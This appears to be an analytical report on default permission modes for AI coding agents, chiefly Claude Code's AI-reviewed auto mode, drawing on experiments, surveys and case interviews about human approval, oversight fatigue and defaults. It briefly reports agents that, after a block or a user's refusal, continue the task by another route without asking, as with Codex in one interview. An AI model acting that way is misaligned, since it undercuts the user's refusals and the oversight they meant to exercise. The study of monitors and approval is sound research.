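Claude Code's interfaces differ in how long they keep a user's switch from auto mode to manual approval, according to Anthropic's documentation. In a terminal, pressing Shift+Tab once switches to manual, but the next session starts in auto mode again unless the user edits a settings file or launches Claude Code with a command-line option. VS Code saves the last choice between manual, automatic edits and auto, and the desktop app saves the mode for each folder. Users who are equally determined to use manual approval could therefore appear to keep the new default at different rates, depending on which interface they use.

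Counts of starting modes are also misleading because users can switch modes during a session. A terminal user who opens five sessions a day and immediately switches each one to manual would be recorded as starting five sessions in auto mode. Before August, a session that started in manual and switched to auto after a minute would have been recorded as starting in manual. A better measure would record the mode in which each action ran.

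Even an exact count of the users who kept the new default would not show how many wanted it. Suppose 1,000 users have no saved mode, and 300 of them would rather approve actions themselves. If only 60 of those 300 save manual mode, 94% of users keep the new default, although only 70% prefer it. Asking all 1,000 to choose a mode would have shown the difference.

A setting can also change while its name stays the same. In January 2026 OpenAI accidentally shortened the "Extended" thinking time in ChatGPT and did not restore it until 4 February. For almost four weeks, people who had switched from the standard setting to Extended got less thinking time than they had chosen. Later versions of auto mode's reviewer also block more actions, for example attempts to merge code that no person has approved or to disable tests that guard security. A developer who selected auto mode in March and left it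 on would count as having kept the same setting, but by September the reviewer was applying different rules.

### How many people went back

Anthropic does not appear to have published the share of users who switched back to manual approval, which would be the most direct evidence of whether people keep the new default. The theories discussed earlier predict that few people switched back, because auto mode seldom reminds them of the setting. Anthropic reported that about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, a payroll company, had included a blocked action. At that rate, someone who runs five sessions a day would encounter a block about every other day, and the agent often finds another approach without asking the user.

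The notice might have led some people to switch back. In the Afghan savings trial, the first payday text prompted about 2% of employees to change their contribution rate. A similar response to Anthropic's notice would leave about 98% of people in auto mode, though programmers may be more willing than those employees to change a setting. People who switch back later will probably do so mostly after seeing the agent make a mistake.

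If a large share of users had instead switched back within weeks, that would count against the prediction about interruptions. It would suggest that trust, loss aversion or fear of blame matters more than saving time. High retention would support the prediction only weakly, because many people may prefer auto mode.

Anthropic could learn more by comparing users who got the new default at different times. Between mid-August and late September, Enterprise and API users still started in manual mode, while Pro, Max and Team users did not. These groups differ in many ways, and administrators make some of the decisions for Enterprise staff, so subscribers on different operating systems might be a closer match. The August default required version 2.1.228 on Mac or Linux but 2.1.233 on Windows, so some otherwise similar subscribers would have received it at slightly different times.

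Such a comparison could also test the claimed benefits. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, its users shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Those users may already have been the most active programmers, since they chose auto mode while it was still opt-in. Comparing everyone eligible for the new default, including people who switched back, with everyone still waiting for it would avoid most of this problem.

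### How users reacted

The published reactions come from people who write about their tools, so they are weak evidence about the typical user. Vonk had moved all his work to auto mode by June, but in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (2026) he considers the new default a different matter, because it also applies to "everyone who never thought about it". He would still configure the mode himself. Vonk counts as someone who kept the new default even though he had chosen auto mode two months before the August change, so retention can't measure that change's influence.

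Ganglani (2026) was more critical. *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, written on 23 November, said that Anthropic had "quietly" made auto mode the default on every plan, and listed settings for readers to review. Anthropic had announced the August switch a week ahead and shown notices in the product, so "quietly" seems unfair to that stage. But an announcement reaches only people who follow such news, and a notice that appears once at the top of a terminal session is easy to miss.

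### Opt-in launches at GitHub and Amazon

GitHub and Amazon released AI-reviewed approval without making it the default. Copilot users have to select "Assisted" with a command in the terminal version or from a menu in the app and VS Code. GitHub made the option generally available in October 2026 but has not said how many people use it. Giri and Raina report how the reviewing model in Amazon's Kiro handled actions inside the company, but not how many customers enabled it.

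The nearest available figure is for OpenAI's own staff, who used more than half of their Codex desktop app tokens under AI-reviewed approval. But they probably hear about new features earlier than ordinary customers.

People who turn on a feature after an opt-in launch have shown some interest in it, but counting them misses people who would like it and never find it. The number who keep a feature after an opt-out launch includes those people, but also people who dislike it and never get round to turning it off. If 20% of similar users chose auto mode under opt-in and 90% kept it under opt-out, the share who prefer it would probably lie somewhere between. Anthropic has run both kinds of launch and could calculate both figures, although the product changed between March and August.

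In the pension studies, opt-in employees slowly caught up with those enrolled automatically. Copilot users should catch up faster, because each approval prompt gives them a reason to look for another setting. However, some may choose "Allow All", which removes the prompts without adding a reviewer, instead of "Assisted", which adds AI review. A user who opens the permissions menu out of frustration could choose either, and may pick "Allow All" to avoid interruptions. Under an opt-out launch like Anthropic's, the same user would already have AI review and less reason to open the menu. A low uptake figure for "Assisted" would be hard to interpret without the figure for "Allow All", since it could mean that most Copilot users still approve actions by hand or that many have stopped reviewing them.

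## Experiments and surveys on approving agents' actions

Approval rates can't distinguish careful users from those who click through every prompt, so researchers have planted requests that people should refuse.

### One dangerous command

In the largest experiment of this kind, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

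Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier, the model that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. People were therefore a poor backup in this test, perhaps because they also found the commands that the classifier missed harder to recognise.

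Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This drop is consistent with habituation, but habituation can't explain most of the approvals, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. Some of the drop may also have occurred because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the command appeared.

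The project was artificial, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Someone protecting a real customer database might read more carefully, and some testers may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much harm. But people are often more careful when they know someone is evaluating them.

Anthropic used the result to support its new default, but did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the test. A reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%. The experiment is good evidence that many people approve dangerous commands, but weaker evidence of how much better the classifier would do in ordinary work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers use.

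### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

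These percentages depend on which sessions the safety system flagged. An invented example shows how the gap could arise even if both modes were equally safe:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 190 | 500 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 12 | 12 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

In the example, the system flags more harmless sessions in auto mode, which could happen if it counted blocked actions as warning signs. Anthropic does not report how often the system flagged sessions in each mode.

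Auto mode was still opt-in, so users had also chosen their own modes. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make that mode look worse. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, whose users may differ from others.

The 6.3% also doesn't measure how often people approved something harmful at a prompt. A user in manual mode might have had an allow-rule for every Python command, so some harmful actions could have run without a prompt. Unlike the experiment, the comparison covers real work, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully people review requests.

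### Rules that people write in advance

People might make better decisions before the agent starts, when they aren't holding up its work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions on a day that included a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach.

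One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. A third group wrote four rules beforehand, which told the assistant whether to act automatically, ask first or never act when it came to spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

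| | Approval of every action | Model review | Participants' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, participants' own rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action and 14.5 points less than model review. Only the 20-point difference remained reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the assistant complete nearly all of the required actions.

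The rules gave little protection because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask first", which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran automatically. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach without stopping any required action, but participants could not know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask first".

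Postponing the decision doesn't explain why this group approved 67% of the overreach it was asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Some of the people most likely to refuse may have chosen "never" and so seen no prompt. But even if we count every action blocked by a "never" rule as a refusal, 60% of overreach went ahead in this group. Perhaps writing rules made people feel protected, so they treated the later prompts as a formality, but Yan's study can't establish the reason.

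No option was preselected for any rule, so participants had to make an active choice, and they chose "ask first" 81% of the time. If most people keep an ask-first default, it may therefore be because they want to be asked, at least if they are like these participants. Before the simulation, participants had also answered questions about similar actions. But they later approved 24 of the 56 cases of overreach that they had said the assistant should never carry out.

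People reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least. Their reports did not differ reliably between designs, so a company could not have told the designs apart by surveying its users about control.

But overreach is not always harmful. In the study, 31 participants had set rules that led the assistant to ask whether to phone the airport to confirm the flight. All of them agreed, and many people would welcome that call. Nothing real was at stake in the simulation. Yan also added some participants to the third group later, without random assignment, but the result was similar when they were excluded.

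Yan's model could only allow an action or ask a person about it, so every refusal in the model-review group came from a person. The group's results therefore do not show how well a product like Claude Code's auto mode would work.

### Why people catch more in some tests

In one experiment, people refused 60% of the actions that overreached when they had to approve every action, but in Anthropic's they refused only 14% of dangerous commands. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a third experiment, in which the refusal rate with an ordinary prompt was between those two. Its 80 unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions.

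| Experiment | Requests that people should refuse | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One planted command per session | 14% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt showing consequences | 6 of 12 | 76% |

People have more reason to keep reading requests when every second or third one is bad. Bad requests are probably much rarer in ordinary work, so the two smaller experiments may make people look more careful than they usually are. The experiments also differed in other ways; for example, a command can be harder to judge than a plain-language request to buy a lounge pass.

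Seeing fewer harmless prompts did not seem to make Yan's participants more careful. Under model review, seven of every ten prompts were about overreach, compared with seven of 18 when people had to review everything themselves. Yet participants approved a similar share of the overreach, 46% under model review and 40% when they reviewed everything. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, though, so fatigue had little time to build up.

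The content of the approval prompt mattered more in the study by Hossain and colleagues. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. An ordinary prompt shows an approved recipient and an unremarkable file name, so even a careful reader might agree. The redesigned prompt includes the user's restriction and shows that the attachment came from the raw rows.

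The redesign cut unsafe approvals from 55% to 24%. A prompt that listed the same facts in time order cut them to 33%. The difference between the two designs could be due to chance, so most of the benefit probably came from adding the information. Only 20 people tested each design, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

The better prompt raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%. Three such decisions a day would exceed the 90-second threshold for switching in the earlier present-bias example. A more informative prompt could therefore help people make better decisions but lead more of them to abandon the setting, unless the agent asked much less often.

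### What developers say they do

Unlike these experiments, surveys cover people's own work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* asked 203 developers in August and September 2026 how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 activities, on a scale from 1 to 5. Overall differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while the type of activity explained only 2.1%.

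53% of developers gave the agent high autonomy in testing, and 34% did so in planning. But 12% supervised testing closely, and 13% let the agent plan independently. A separate default for each activity would therefore still leave many developers with a setting they didn't want.

About 70% of the variation is unexplained. Some of it is measurement error, and some probably comes from individual habits. One developer may trust an agent with tests but not documentation, while another does the reverse. The survey does not show that each developer gives agents the same autonomy for all work.

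Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewing the code afterwards may not reveal that a command deleted data or exposed a password.

The 61% are those who were often careless with at least one of seven types of action. Across the whole sample, the share who were often careless with a single type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can also be sensible. Developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in the code, reported being more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands.

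Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't make people careless. Developers who take more risks may come across more problems, and some respondents may tick more boxes in general. Hearing about an accident is also different from losing one's own work, which could still lead someone to change settings.

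In the same survey, only 27% of developers said they usually used the model their tool selected by default, and 73% said they matched the model to the difficulty of the task. This counts against a simple version of the prediction that people keep defaults that don't interrupt them. A weak answer or a large bill can draw attention to the choice of model, and only 9% said that cost and usage limits did not affect how they used agents. An overly permissive autonomy setting, however, may produce no such sign for months.

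### Does repeated approval show a preference?

Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could select more than one answer. Most (76.6%) also said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests.

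In the accompanying interviews with 18 practitioners, one said they "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another often approved without much thought when rushing to deliver work. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure, and that a permission system should not treat them as evidence of what a person will want in future.

In Anthropic's experiment, 86% of the testers approved the dangerous command, so a program that learned preferences from clicks would wrongly count them as wanting it to run. Allow-rules that a product suggests after several approvals can have the same problem.

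But repeated approval can also reflect a settled preference. A developer who has allowed the same test command fifty times probably wants it to run. A product could identify these preferences by showing people their past approvals when no task is waiting and asking which they would make permanent. The interviews suggest that fatigue and time pressure affect some approvals, but can't show what share.

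A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but continued the task another way. The interviewee could not tell whether this respected the earlier refusals. So a person may read every prompt and refuse the right ones, but still not know whether the agent stayed within the limits they meant to set.

### Wanting control and using it

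People often say they want more control than they use. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can work with files, websites and email. In one task, the agent emailed a professor without first showing the student the message. The students rated their wish for the agent to ask first in this task at an average of 4.65 out of 5, and all 20 said the lack of confirmation was the riskiest part of the task. One student wanted a final check even after telling the agent to send the email.

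For the other four tasks, the average rating was between 2.4 and 2.85. The students mainly wanted a prompt before actions that they could not undo and that another person would see. An ask-first default that also covers routine file edits would give them far more prompts than they wanted. The study did not test how they would answer those prompts.

Professional developers express similar wishes. In the survey of 203 developers, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions. Yet 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Someone can want to be asked about a rare dangerous action and still approve routine requests without reading them closely.

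Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then observed them coding with an AI assistant. None of those observed included security requirements in their first instructions, even those who had just described the relevant weaknesses. Interviews alone would have made them look more careful than they were. The study examined the instructions people gave rather than the actions they approved, but the same gap between what people say and what they do could exist at an approval prompt.

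People may also fail to notice how much an agent influences them. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts work with a coding agent on a policy question. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

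Surveys of approval habits have the same weakness. Someone who approved a dangerous command without noticing can't report it later, and someone who says they read requests carefully may still misunderstand them. An employer could check survey answers by adding harmless test requests to the everyday work of consenting staff and comparing their decisions with what they reported. This would also avoid the main weakness of Anthropic's experiment, because staff would be working on their own projects.

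## When experts and organisations override defaults

Experts often change only the settings whose effects they can see, and many firms have kept defaults for years that they were never prompted to review. In principle, experts should depend less on defaults than other people do, because they are more likely to have a settled preference, understand the other options and notice when a default is bad. Organisations could have a similar advantage because they can pay someone to choose their settings.

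### Economists and carbon offsets

An experiment with environmental economists is often taken to show that expertise weakens the effect of defaults. *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option* (Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues, 2011) used the online registration form for a 2008 conference in Gothenburg. The form asked people flying there whether they wanted to pay to offset their flight's carbon emissions, at €10 for flights from within Europe or €40 from elsewhere. For each person, the form randomly preselected "offset", "do not offset" or neither.

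| Share who paid for the offset | Opt-in | Opt-out | Active choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 240 participants | 39% | 43% | 47% |
| 154 flying from within Europe | 50% | 55% | 56% |
| 86 flying from outside Europe | 21% | 14% | 34% |

The default effect was 4 percentage points overall, which could easily be due to chance. Among people from outside Europe, fewer paid under opt-out than under opt-in, but that difference could also be due to chance.

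With about 80 people in each group, the margin of error on the overall effect is roughly 15 points either way, so the true effect could be anything from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 19. That range excludes the 27-point average from the pooled experiments, at least for these economists, but not an effect half that size.

Löfgren and colleagues conclude that defaults influence people less as they gain experience. They suggest that inexperienced people may work out what they want only when they see the choice, and may be more likely to take the default as a recommendation. They also cite research by List that found highly experienced consumers hardly overvalued what they already owned.

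But no group of non-experts saw the same form, so the conclusion depends on a comparison with earlier studies of other choices. Defaults sometimes make almost no difference to non-experts either, as in White and colleagues' first donation experiment and Chandrashekar and colleagues' repeat of the survey-consent experiment. Jachimowicz and colleagues also found some evidence that defaults matter less in environmental decisions. The economists may have ignored the default because of the kind of choice they faced rather than because of their expertise.

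Comparing professors with other participants at the same conference avoids some of these problems. Löfgren and colleagues did this and found no reliable difference in how the default influenced the two groups, but with so few people they could have missed a moderate one.

These economists had probably thought about carbon offsets long before they saw the form, but an expert programmer may have no opinion on which actions an agent should take without asking.

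### What administrators change

Professional administrators are a closer comparison for the people who configure AI agents. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015), in *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, studied a commercial storage system, which companies use to keep files on a network. The manufacturer's support system recorded the settings of many thousands of customers every week, and the researchers compared each customer's latest settings with the defaults. The system had 412 options:

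| Share of customers who had changed the option | Number of options | Share of options |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90% | 10 | 2% |
| More than 50%, up to 90% | 15 | 4% |
| From 1% to 50% | 164 | 40% |
| Less than 1%, but not zero | 127 | 31% |
| None | 96 | 23% |

Administrators at the average customer had changed at least 16 options, although only 6% of the options had been changed by most customers. The ten most popular changes account for at least nine of the average customer's total, and the next fifteen for at least seven more. In Spool's study of Microsoft Word, by contrast, fewer than 5% of people had changed any options.

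Many of the options that nearly everyone changed describe the customer's own system, so the manufacturer could not have supplied a good value in advance. Changing these options therefore does not show that administrators rejected the manufacturer's advice.

Visibility seems to explain much of the rest. Xu and colleagues had two people label each option as having an obvious outside effect, such as turning on backups, or controlling something internal, such as how the program arranges data in memory. Administrators changed the options with obvious effects more often. The pattern was similar in smaller samples of settings files for the MySQL database and the Apache web server. Many of those files came from people asking for help online, so they are less representative than the storage records.

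The researchers also examined configuration errors that users of four systems had reported. In 137 of the 332 cases with enough detail, or 41%, the user had wrongly kept a default. Some users of Hadoop, which stores and processes data across many machines, kept a default that put their data in a temporary folder, and the data disappeared when the machines restarted.

The 41% shows that professionals can keep a dangerous setting until something breaks. It doesn't measure how often kept defaults cause trouble, because people rarely report a default that works. Xu and colleagues suggest that there are too many options for people to check each one carefully. One part of Hadoop went from 17 options in 2006 to 173 in 2013.

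Like Hadoop's default temporary folder setting, an act-first default may work well for months, so an administrator with hundreds of other settings to consider has little reason to look at it.

### A permission that programmers rarely restrict

GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share code, provides a test of whether experts override a permission that is granted silently by default. Programmers can write workflows, which are files that tell GitHub to test or publish a project automatically. Each workflow has a temporary key to the project while it runs. For several years, the default key let the workflow change the project's code as well as read it, so an attacker who gained control of one step could alter the code. Programmers could restrict the key by adding a "permissions" field to the file.

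At first, hardly any GitHub workflows used the `permissions` field to set what their access key could do. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 projects. Only about 900, or 0.2%, used the field, and 62% of those restricted the key to reading.

Koishybayev and colleagues describe the other 99.8% as having more access than they should, which probably overstates the problem. Some workflows need to change the code, and the sample favoured these because the researchers found projects by looking for workflows that had acted on GitHub. An owner might also have set a stricter default for the whole project, outside the workflow file. The field was probably only a few months old when data collection ended in July 2021.

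A later study by Huang and Lin, *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, followed 18,938 workflows in popular, active projects. In December 2022, 84.7% of them had no permissions field. By September 2024, 74.9% still had none. Over those 21 months, the number of workflows without the field fell by only about one in nine, while GitHub kept promoting better security.

Programmers have changed the ask-first default in coding agents much faster than they have added permissions fields to workflows. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. The share of workflows with a permissions field grew by about half a percentage point a month. Although the first rate is based on users and the second on files, the difference is large and fits the prediction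 that people abandon a default sooner when it interrupts them than when it is silent.

Another possible explanation is that programmers make convenient changes and avoid inconvenient ones, whether or not the default interrupts them. An allow-rule saves them time, while restricting a workflow takes time and may stop it from working. UpGuard's finding that only 1.1% of Claude Code settings files contained a rule forbidding an action fits this explanation too.

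To separate the two, researchers would need either a default that shows no prompts but that people could save time by changing, or prompts that people could stop only by choosing a stricter setting. Apple's tracking prompt is close to the second case, but many iPhone users wanted privacy anyway, and they were not choosing as experts.

Knowing the advice also does not guarantee that programmers will follow it. GitHub's documentation recommends that workflows refer to other people's code by an identifier for one exact version, because someone could otherwise replace the code later. Only about 1% of references in the sample from Koishybayev and colleagues did this. The researchers also warned 333 projects that they might have published a password or key. Eleven confirmed an accidental leak and fixed it. Most did not reply, and some had published the value on purpose because a testing service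 required it.

Most of the 203 surveyed developers did not rely on their agent's default model. But programmers have less reason to fix a workflow with too much access, because the extra access causes no problems unless someone attacks the workflow.

According to Palo Alto Networks' *Third-Party GitHub Actions*, GitHub eventually changed the default itself, switching the key to mostly read-only access for new organisations in February 2023. Limiting the change to new organisations avoids breaking old workflows, but it leaves existing organisations with broad access until someone changes the setting. Claude Code's August switch, by contrast, moved existing users who had not saved a mode.

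### Firms on green electricity

Firms may also keep a default that costs them money. *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults* (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2021) studied more than 200,000 households and 8,000 businesses in Switzerland. Two electricity suppliers offered customers conventional power, renewable power or a premium renewable package. The suppliers then moved existing customers to the ordinary renewable package, which cost slightly more, unless the customers opted out.

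University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change*, a summary from Liebe's employer, gives the share on conventional power:

| Customers | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A, households | 97% | 15% |
| Supplier A, small and medium-sized firms | 97% | 23% |
| Supplier B, households | 99% | 11% |
| Supplier B, small and medium-sized firms | 99% | 15% |

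Six years into the new system at supplier A, 71% of the firms and 80% of the households were still on the renewable package, so firms were only somewhat more likely to leave. No comparison group kept the old default, but the new default is the likely reason so many customers moved at once.

Customers who used more electricity paid more in total for staying on the renewable package. If customers were weighing this cost against the effort of switching, heavy users should have been much more likely to leave. Liebe and colleagues found that consumption had only a weak effect on whether customers left. Many may not have noticed the extra cost, or may have been happy to pay it. Firms may also have stayed because they could advertise that they used green electricity.

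In larger organisations, the person who would have to change a default often gains nothing from doing so. If an employee spends an afternoon comparing tariffs, the company keeps the savings. So an organisation could keep a costly default even if every employee is good at managing their own money. The Swiss figures aren't evidence for or against this idea, because in a small firm the owner may both pay the bill and choose the tariff.

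A green electricity default doesn't interrupt anyone, and a wrong choice rarely does serious harm. The Swiss firms' choices are therefore weak evidence of how an organisation would respond to an agent that interrupts staff all day. They are better evidence about a default that lets the agent act without asking first, which an organisation could keep for years unless something drew attention to it.

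### How an administrator's choice reaches staff

An administrator can use managed settings to replace the developer's starting mode in every employee's copy of the agent. New employees may not know who chose the new mode.

An employer's default could influence staff more than a developer's, because employees may read it as company policy and expect less blame if they keep it. Nobody appears to have tested this for AI agents.

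GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* describes how administrators can prevent staff from loosening a setting. Since June 2026, administrators have been able to stop Copilot's command-line program and VS Code from automatically skipping permission prompts by adding one line to a file in a private company project. Copilot downloads the file and applies it to everyone licensed through the company's enterprise account. By October, according to GitHub, administrators could block "Allow All" while leaving the AI-reviewed mode available.

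This control is off by default, so staff can skip the prompts unless an administrator adds the line. A company that has never considered the question therefore leaves the decision to each employee. GitHub does not report how many administrators have used the control.

Staff who are banned from skipping prompts may click through them instead. Leaving AI review available gives staff another way to avoid interruptions, so the ban probably works better with that option than alone.

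Administrators have less reason than staff to abandon an ask-first default, because they may never see the prompts. In the earlier example, a user spent 400 seconds a day on approvals. If 550 employees did the same, the company would lose about 61 hours of work every day. An administrator who doesn't use the agent would lose none of that time, and would hear about the prompts only when colleagues complained.

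One administrator's decision can also distort statistics about users. Suppose that 40 companies with ten staff each keep the developer's default, while one company with 600 staff replaces it. In a survey of users, 60% would no longer have the default, although only one of 41 administrators changed it. To learn how organisations behave, a developer should count administrators' decisions separately from the number of people they affect.

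### Three companies that adopted auto mode

Anthropic has described several companies that moved to AI-reviewed approval before it became the default. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed staff at three of them for Anthropic's blog. Anthropic chose the customers and published the interviews on the day it announced the new default. The cases are useful for the reasons people gave, but they can't show how common those reasons are, and they leave out any company that tried auto mode and rejected it.

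Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, is the clearest example of an administrator's choice becoming everyone's default. It gave Claude Code to all 550 employees in February 2026, including people outside engineering. According to Anthropic, it later used managed settings to make auto mode their default. Before that, it had maintained lists of approved commands by hand. Evan Magnussen, who manages its platform engineering, told Vorwerck that this was tedious and the lists often rejected commands that combined several steps.

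Most of Magnussen's colleagues now use auto mode in every session, but the company made it their default, so they may be keeping it out of inertia as well as preference.

Gusto, the payroll company, had a different reason. Anthropic reports that engineers there were so tired of approval requests that they were starting to skip permission checks entirely. Auto mode was less strict than approving every action but stricter than what some engineers would otherwise have used, so the company saw it as a security improvement. Whether it made Gusto safer depends on how many engineers would have turned the checks off, which neither company has said.

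Martin Emde, the Gusto engineer who described this fatigue, started 2,425 Claude Code sessions between December and early August, or about ten a day, including weekends. Emde also works on the team that provides AI tools to other developers. Someone who uses an agent this much has a far stronger reason to replace an ask-first default than an employee who opens it once a week.

Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, disliked approving everything an AI agent did, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions. One engineer, Kai Zhou, built a prototype that sent each action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed the rest to a person through Slack. Zhou dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

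Staff at all three companies still make similar exceptions. Zhou returns to manual approval when Claude Code reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Magnussen configured auto mode not to approve emails and Slack messages to other people. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, switches to a stricter mode for work on live systems and manually checks every action except file edits. Vorwerck quotes Kunsman's reason: "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens."

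These exceptions match what the students in the OpenClaw experiment wanted, which was a prompt before irreversible actions that another person would see. They also show that an override can be temporary. Kunsman uses auto mode for most work and a stricter mode for a few tasks, so a record of his usual setting would miss the tasks on which he is most careful.

### What organisations say they allow

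Surveys cover many more companies than these interviews, but in much less detail. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said their organisations now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, adds that the respondents came from ten markets and that Illumio published the research. Illumio sells software for limiting what computer systems can reach, so it has a reason to stress the risks.

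A company could be among the 70% after handing over a single type of decision, so the figure doesn't show that agents in these companies usually act without approval. It also doesn't show that administrators overrode a default. A company on Claude Code's Team plan, for example, could have moved to AI-reviewed approval in August because Anthropic changed the default and nobody changed it back.

Fewer respondents were comfortable with specific risky actions. According to Lagonsin, 29% would let AI deploy code changes without supervision, and 26% would let it grant or revoke access permissions. Darktrace, another security company, reports that 70% of security professionals let AI act in their security operations only with human approval, while 14% let it take some action independently. This is compatible with Illumio's result because responding to a cyberattack is a narrower and riskier task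 than the decisions Illumio asked about.

A larger survey gives a result between these. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with annual revenue above $500 million. For each of five kinds of AI, between 54% and 59% said their team's systems could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. Some of these systems are far simpler than an AI agent. Respondents also reported what they believed their teams had, and they may not have checked.

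Their beliefs could easily be wrong. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports a survey of 202 IT and security leaders for the security company Cequence. Although 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% had restricted them to that level, so at least 61% were confident without having done so. Cequence says the remaining organisations gave agents broad standing permissions, which some reviewed periodically and others rarely or never.

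This looks like inertia, but the survey doesn't show whether broad access was the default or something the company chose. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, thinks companies don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes", as Zorz quotes him. Employees who keep putting off pension enrolment until next month follow the same pattern. His explanation is an opinion, however, and Illumio sells a remedy for the problem.

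### When an override is likely

Six conditions could make experts or organisations more likely to override a default. They have very different amounts of evidence, and some lead to a looser setting while others lead to a stricter one:

| Condition | Likely change to an agent's setting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap, visible control | Either direction | Good, mostly from other products |
| Frequent use | Looser, if the default interrupts | Moderate, but not from experiments |
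| A legal duty | Whatever the law requires | Good for pensions, none found for agents |
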